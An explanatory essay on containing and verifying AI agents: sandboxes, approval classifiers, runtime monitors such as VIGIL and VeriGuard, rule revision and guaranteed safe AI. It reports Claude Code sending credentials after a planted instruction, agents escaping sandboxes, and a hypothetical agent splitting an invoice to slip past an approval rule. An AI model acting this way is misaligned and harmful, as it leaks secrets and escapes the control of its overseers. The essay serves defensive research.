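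Anthropic relies on these boundaries partly because people are poor monitors. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The sandbox reduced requests by 84%. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary steps, an instruction to send secret credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for suspicious text from outsiders could not have caught it, but a network block would have stopped the transfer.

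A classifier that approves commands in the user's place lets through about 17% of actions that exceed Claude's task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Willison describes an attack on the classifier by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it succeeds 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's attempt.

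Isolation can also conflict with monitoring and reliability. Security software on a company's computers cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators get only event logs after the fact. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where nothing could grant it an exception. It later moved the part that communicates with the model outside, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. In November 2026, Willison released sandbox software with a similar division.

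Anthropic reports that standard components such as hypervisors and gVisor held, while its own additions failed. This is useful evidence for relying on standard components, but it dates from May 2026, three months before Trail of Bits published its test. Components that have withstood years of human attacks may do less well against a model that can search for flaws continuously.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

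The most direct test would put the same model, with its safeguards off, into a series of sandboxes: a container, an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a stripped-down one and a formally verified one. Each sandbox should have the same time limit and no route to the real internet. If escapes stopped once engineers had removed unnecessary code and connections, Coder's chief executive would be largely right. If only the formally verified sandbox stopped them, the case for formally verified isolation would be much stronger. Testers would have to repeat this with each new generation of models, since a newer model might escape a sandbox that had held an older one.

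A common scale would make such results easier to compare. TechRadar describes one, published in March 2026, that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including files, network and credentials. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing enforces the limit, 1 means the program inside can ignore it, and 3 means the kernel enforces it irreversibly. The scale will be useful if sandboxes with higher scores prove harder to escape, which the test above could measure. Scorers would probably have missed the problem at OpenAI if they had looked only at the containers and not at the package server.

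Complete mediation can be tested with less work. The firm could set the office agent's gate to refuse everything, ask the agent to do its normal work in a test environment, and record all activity outside the gate. Any payment, message or address lookup that still got through would reveal a route the gate does not control. If nothing got through, that would be weaker evidence that the gate controls every route, because the agent might not have looked for another one.

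Outsiders also need better access to real incidents. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens, one of the designers of Guillotine, calls the companies' accounts plausible but says the public cannot fully verify them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce what they did. With that access, investigators could repeat the July tests with the package server cut off from the internet and see whether the agents found another way out.

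## Can the specification be written, and does it say what people mean?

Even a gate that nothing can bypass enforces only the rules it has. Suppose the firm stops approving small bills by hand and lets its software approve any invoice under £500. The office agent receives an invoice for £8,000, splits it into 20 invoices of £400, and pays them all. The software approved each payment beforehand, so the run satisfies the payment rule, and a proof that the software enforces the rule is still correct. But the firm wanted an employee to check large bills, and the agent paid this one without that check.

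The firm could add a limit on the running total for each supplier $s$:

$$\sum_{x \in A_s} \text{amount}(x) \leq 500,$$

where $A_s$ is the set of invoices from $s$ that the software has approved automatically in the past 30 days. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a monitor whose rules can include counts and totals. Its counters cover one session, so catching an agent that spread the payments over 20 sessions would require a counter that lasts longer. The new rule also has faults of its own. It would send a caterer who bills £150 a week back to manual approval, and it would miss a fraudster who bills under 20 different names.

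Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish validating requirements from verifying a system against them. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation means judging whether the requirements would keep the system safe in its environment, and it depends on people's skill in thinking of hazards. They regard assumptions about the environment as often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job. The payment rule relied on the assumption that an approval meant a person had looked at the invoice. When the firm automated small approvals, it made that assumption false but left the rule unchanged.

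ContrAgent lets developers write such assumptions down separately from the agent's duties, so that the monitor can distinguish a failed assumption from a violation by the agent. It also checks whether rules conflict. Neither feature would reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down.

### Rules from existing documents

Many rules for agents are already written in English. Skills, the packaged instructions and scripts that developers add to agents, often include rules such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that translates these rules into temporal logic and checks whether the agent follows them as it runs.

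One of their examples is an agent that finds moving objects in dashcam video. The agent estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to separate moving objects from the background, and checks the format of the final file. The rules require it to check certain intermediate results before using them:

$$\Box\,\forall x.\,\big(\text{needs check}(x) \land \text{use}(x) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{checked}(x)\big).$$

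In the recorded run, the agent never checked its estimate of the camera's movement. The final file passed its own check, but that was for a different $x$, so the run broke the rule.

VIGIL turns the agent's tool calls into events with named values. Claude Opus 4.6 then translates the English rules, using only actions and values that appear in the run. Ordinary software rejects any translated rule that it cannot connect to the events, and a solver checks the run against each remaining rule. The language model therefore influences the rules but does not judge whether the agent broke them.

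Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent (which turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls), and Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each run as a whole.

| System | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were real (its precision). Its precision was high partly because nearly half the runs contained violations. If only one run in 1,000 did, about 1% of its alarms would be real at the same error rates. VIGIL's advantage over the judge also depends on the kind of rule. On AgentDojo, where a single tool call often reveals the violation, the judge did almost exactly as well.

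Some of the false alarms came from bad translations. One rule covered bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single event. VIGIL also missed a violation in which a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, because the monitor recorded the call to the script but not the steps inside it.

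Li and colleagues left out runs where the specification was ambiguous or the record lacked the evidence to judge. This was reasonable, because such runs have no clear right answer to score against. The test therefore measures how well VIGIL handles clear rules, but ordinary company documents also contain many unclear ones.

### Rules missing from the documents

Li and colleagues then tested VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, replacing outside commands with harmless stand-ins. It raised 44 alarms, and they confirmed 34 as violations. In some cases the agent had ignored a clear rule. For example, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date, but the agent carried on after its version check failed.

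In other cases the documents themselves were flawed. NVIDIA's skills for running jobs on shared GPUs set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs. NVIDIA acknowledged that this could waste money. Cloudflare's skills included an example that broke their own rule about handling secrets.

A faithful translation cannot supply a rule that the document lacks. In a similar case, involving software-testing skills from Trail of Bits, Li and colleagues derived the missing rule from another program's documentation, which required someone to know where to look.

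Rules from a skill's own documents can also be untrustworthy. Li and colleagues assume an attacker may control the skill but the agent's operator supplies the specification. If the office agent's owner copied the rules from a malicious invoice reader's documents, VIGIL would enforce the attacker's rules.

### When a language model writes the rule and its proof

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the program that enforces a rule. The user describes the rule in English, and the model writes a Python function $p$ along with conditions that should hold before and after it runs. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

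$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\},$$

which means that if $C_{\text{pre}}$ holds when $p$ starts, then $p$ finishes and $C_{\text{post}}$ holds afterwards. If the proof fails, the model uses the error message to revise its work.

The weakness is that a model writes both the program and the conditions from the same request. If the firm asks for manual approval of "large" invoices, meaning those over £1,000, the model might take "large" to mean over £10,000. Both the function and its conditions would then use £10,000, and the proof would succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, but if no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.

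During the run, a language model also supplies the values that the function checks. If it misreads £8,000 as £800, the function will correctly apply the rule to the wrong amount.

Miculicich and colleagues do not directly report how often the generated rules are wrong, but their test with simulated attacks provides indirect evidence. In that test, 53.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, and about 10% succeeded against an agent protected by the first draft of the policies. Clarifying and testing the policies reduced the success rate to zero before the formal proof. The first drafts therefore had significant gaps, and the proof added no measurable protection in this test.

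Asking a language model whether each action complied with the rules also stopped every attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the agent completed 40.2% of its tasks under that defence, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. Much of VeriGuard's advantage probably came from telling the agent which rule it had broken and letting it plan again, since the agent completed only 44.6% of its tasks when VeriGuard just blocked the offending tool call.

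VeriGuard was also tested on two other benchmarks with known correct answers. In the test of access to hospital records, it made every decision correctly. In the test of web tasks, it caught 99% to 100% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of the actions it refused were permitted. These results are encouraging for access rules, which are among the easiest rules to write precisely.

### Two translations that changed the rule

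Researchers can make translation errors too. In Kamath and colleagues' work on Agent-C, one shop rule lets the agent confirm a customer's identity by email, or by name and zip code. The formula they print as an example accepts only email, so it would reject a customer identified by name and zip code. Another rule allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Its formula checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so by itself it would accept someone else's gift card, although the shop's other software might reject it.

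Agent-C's perfect conformance scores could not reveal such differences, because they count only violations of the formulas. Moon and Varshney's proposed test for clauses that never apply would not reveal them either, because both formulas apply to real actions.

A better test would be to have two people or models translate the rule separately. A solver could then search for an action that one version allows and the other forbids, much as OpenShell compares a policy with its maximum. For the refund rule, the solver might find a refund to a stranger's gift card, and the shop's manager could decide whether to allow it. This would not catch a mistake that both translators made.

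### Letting an AI revise the rules

A correct rule can go out of date. Suppose the firm requires employees to review at least 90% of incoming invoices within one day. After two employees leave, reviews take longer and the monitor raises constant alarms. An AI might propose allowing three days instead. But an AI that could rewrite the rule freely might weaken it until the alarms stopped.

In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026), an AI can propose changes to the rule, but separate software decides whether to adopt them. The designer marks part of the rule as protected, and every later version must still cover that part. For the office agent, the protected part could be invoices that give a new bank account. The designer also limits how far the deadline and the required percentage can change.

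Lanotte's main finding is that these restrictions are not enough. Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive while the firm is testing the three-day rule, and 50 of them give a new bank account. Employees review 940 of the 950 others in time, but none of the 50. The overall rate is

$$\frac{940 + 0}{1{,}000} = 94\%,$$

which is above the required 90%, even though employees missed every one of the most dangerous invoices. The revised rule still covers those invoices, so a check of its wording would find nothing wrong.

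In Lanotte's simulations, this happened with a simple, non-malicious model that ranked proposals by their predicted overall success and was not given the success rate for protected cases. Lanotte proposes requiring enough evidence of success both overall and for protected cases alone, using only cases that arise after the AI has made its proposal. Collecting this evidence can be slow. If 5% of invoices are protected, it takes about 6,000 invoices to get 300 protected cases.

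A rule may also change before a case is finished. If an invoice arrives under the one-day rule and the firm adopts the three-day rule that afternoon, Lanotte still applies the one-day deadline. Otherwise, a later rule change could turn a violation into a success.

Lanotte also proves an upper limit on the risk of ever wrongly certifying a revision during the system's life. The proof covers the cases used as evidence, and extending it to future cases requires assuming that conditions stay stable. The method depends on the designer choosing the right protected part. If the designer didn't think of new bank accounts, the separate test would not measure them.

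### The case for guaranteed safe AI

All these rules concern events that software can record, but supporters of guaranteed safe AI want proofs about the effects of those events on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

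One way to write such a guarantee is

$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's way of choosing actions, $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of world models that allows for uncertainty about how the world works. For the office agent, the models would cover suppliers, employees, fraudsters and the bank, and "harm" might mean losing more than £10,000 to fraud in a year.

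This approach is attractive because nobody would have to list every trick in advance. A limit on fraud losses would cover the split invoice, which a rule about approvals misses, as well as tricks nobody has thought of, provided the models represented them. Nobody would have to trust the AI either, because a separate program would check its proof. Engineers already do something similar for aircraft when they prove that a simple backup controller can always take over in time.

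The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was meant to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in safety-critical areas. In late 2025, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency decided to move effort away from one part of the programme and expand another. The core mission is still to build mathematical tools for assuring AI, but the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

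ARIA (2025) explained that the programme needs to have an impact sooner because AI may change society sooner than expected, and that feedback comes faster in information technology. ARIA also wants to protect critical systems such as power grids from cyberattacks. An earlier US programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could be meaningfully secure, and ARIA hopes AI will make such software faster and cheaper to produce.

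These are good reasons, and the tools could be valuable. But a proof that a power grid's control software is secure has more in common with the seL4 proof than with a proof about an AI's effects on society. The programme's first applications may therefore do little to test the larger ambition.

### Dickson's objection

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while we can only model the physical world approximately. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software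 would leave about 80% of the risk.

Other risks are much harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed starting data, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, pointing out how much of human DNA and RNA biologists still do not understand.

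The guarantee applies to the real world only if the world behaves like one of the models in $\mathcal{M}$, which the proof cannot establish. Adding models makes a match more likely, but the bound then has to hold for all of them, including any in which the AI causes harm.

Dickson expects AI to help more with proving theorems than with building models of the world. The PocketFlow test is a small piece of evidence for this, since Claude wrote proofs that the checker accepted but also wrote a clause that restricted nothing. He also argues that a proof about a machine is of little use unless someone can show that the actual machine matches it. Remote attestation can help with the software, but checking the wiring requires physical inspection.

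### A narrower kind of guarantee

In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader accepts some of his criticism of the boldest claims but argues that he overlooks narrower proposals. These include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. None of these requires simulating a human body. Supporters also argue that proofs will become more valuable as attackers become more capable, and easier to produce as AI learns to write them.

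The reply is right that these claims are much easier to prove. A synthesiser that compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences is like a payment program that compares each account with a list of suppliers. Engineers could prove that the synthesiser's software refuses every order that matches, and inspect the machine to make sure it runs that software.

But a narrower claim also brings back the gap between the rule and its purpose. Someone could order a modified pathogen that is not on the list, or order short pieces from several machines and join them, much as the office agent split the invoice. The proof would still be useful because it would rule out the easiest route, but it would not show that customers cannot make a dangerous pathogen.

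Dickson's argument is therefore strong against a general promise that an AI will do no harm, but much weaker against a proof that a particular machine will refuse particular requests. Similarly, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but does not regard this as a substitute for work on AI safety.

### From payments to honesty

Exact rules are easiest to write when software can read all their terms, such as file paths, account numbers or network addresses, from a record. The table lists possible rules for the office agent.

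| Aim | A rule that software can check | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep other files private | The agent opens files only inside one folder | Sensitive files that someone put in that folder |
| Pay only genuine bills | The account is on the supplier list, and automatic approvals stay below a running total | Whether the supplier did the work |
| Prevent data leaks | The agent connects only to listed servers, using the firm's own credentials | What those servers do with the data |
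| Summarise invoices honestly | The supplier, amount and account match the invoice record | Misleading wording and omissions |
| Avoid harm | Rules against particular harmful actions | Harm that nobody has described |

Honesty is harder to specify because it depends on what the reader will come to believe. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. An invoice summary could likewise give every figure correctly but omit that the supplier changed its bank account yesterday. The firm could add a rule about that omission, but only after someone had thought of it. Harm is even harder to specify because it depends on what people do after the agent acts.

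A monitor could enforce a minimum score from a classifier for honesty or harm. Like BEAVER's results on toxic text, this check would be only as reliable as the classifier. An attacker could also search for text that misleads both the classifier and the employee.

The firm can sometimes avoid relying on the agent's honesty. The approval screen could show employees the original invoice instead of the agent's summary, and display the recipient's account number next to the one on the supplier list. An exact rule could then require the agent to pay the same amount to the same account that the employee saw. The employee might still approve a bad invoice, but not because the agent had described it misleadingly.
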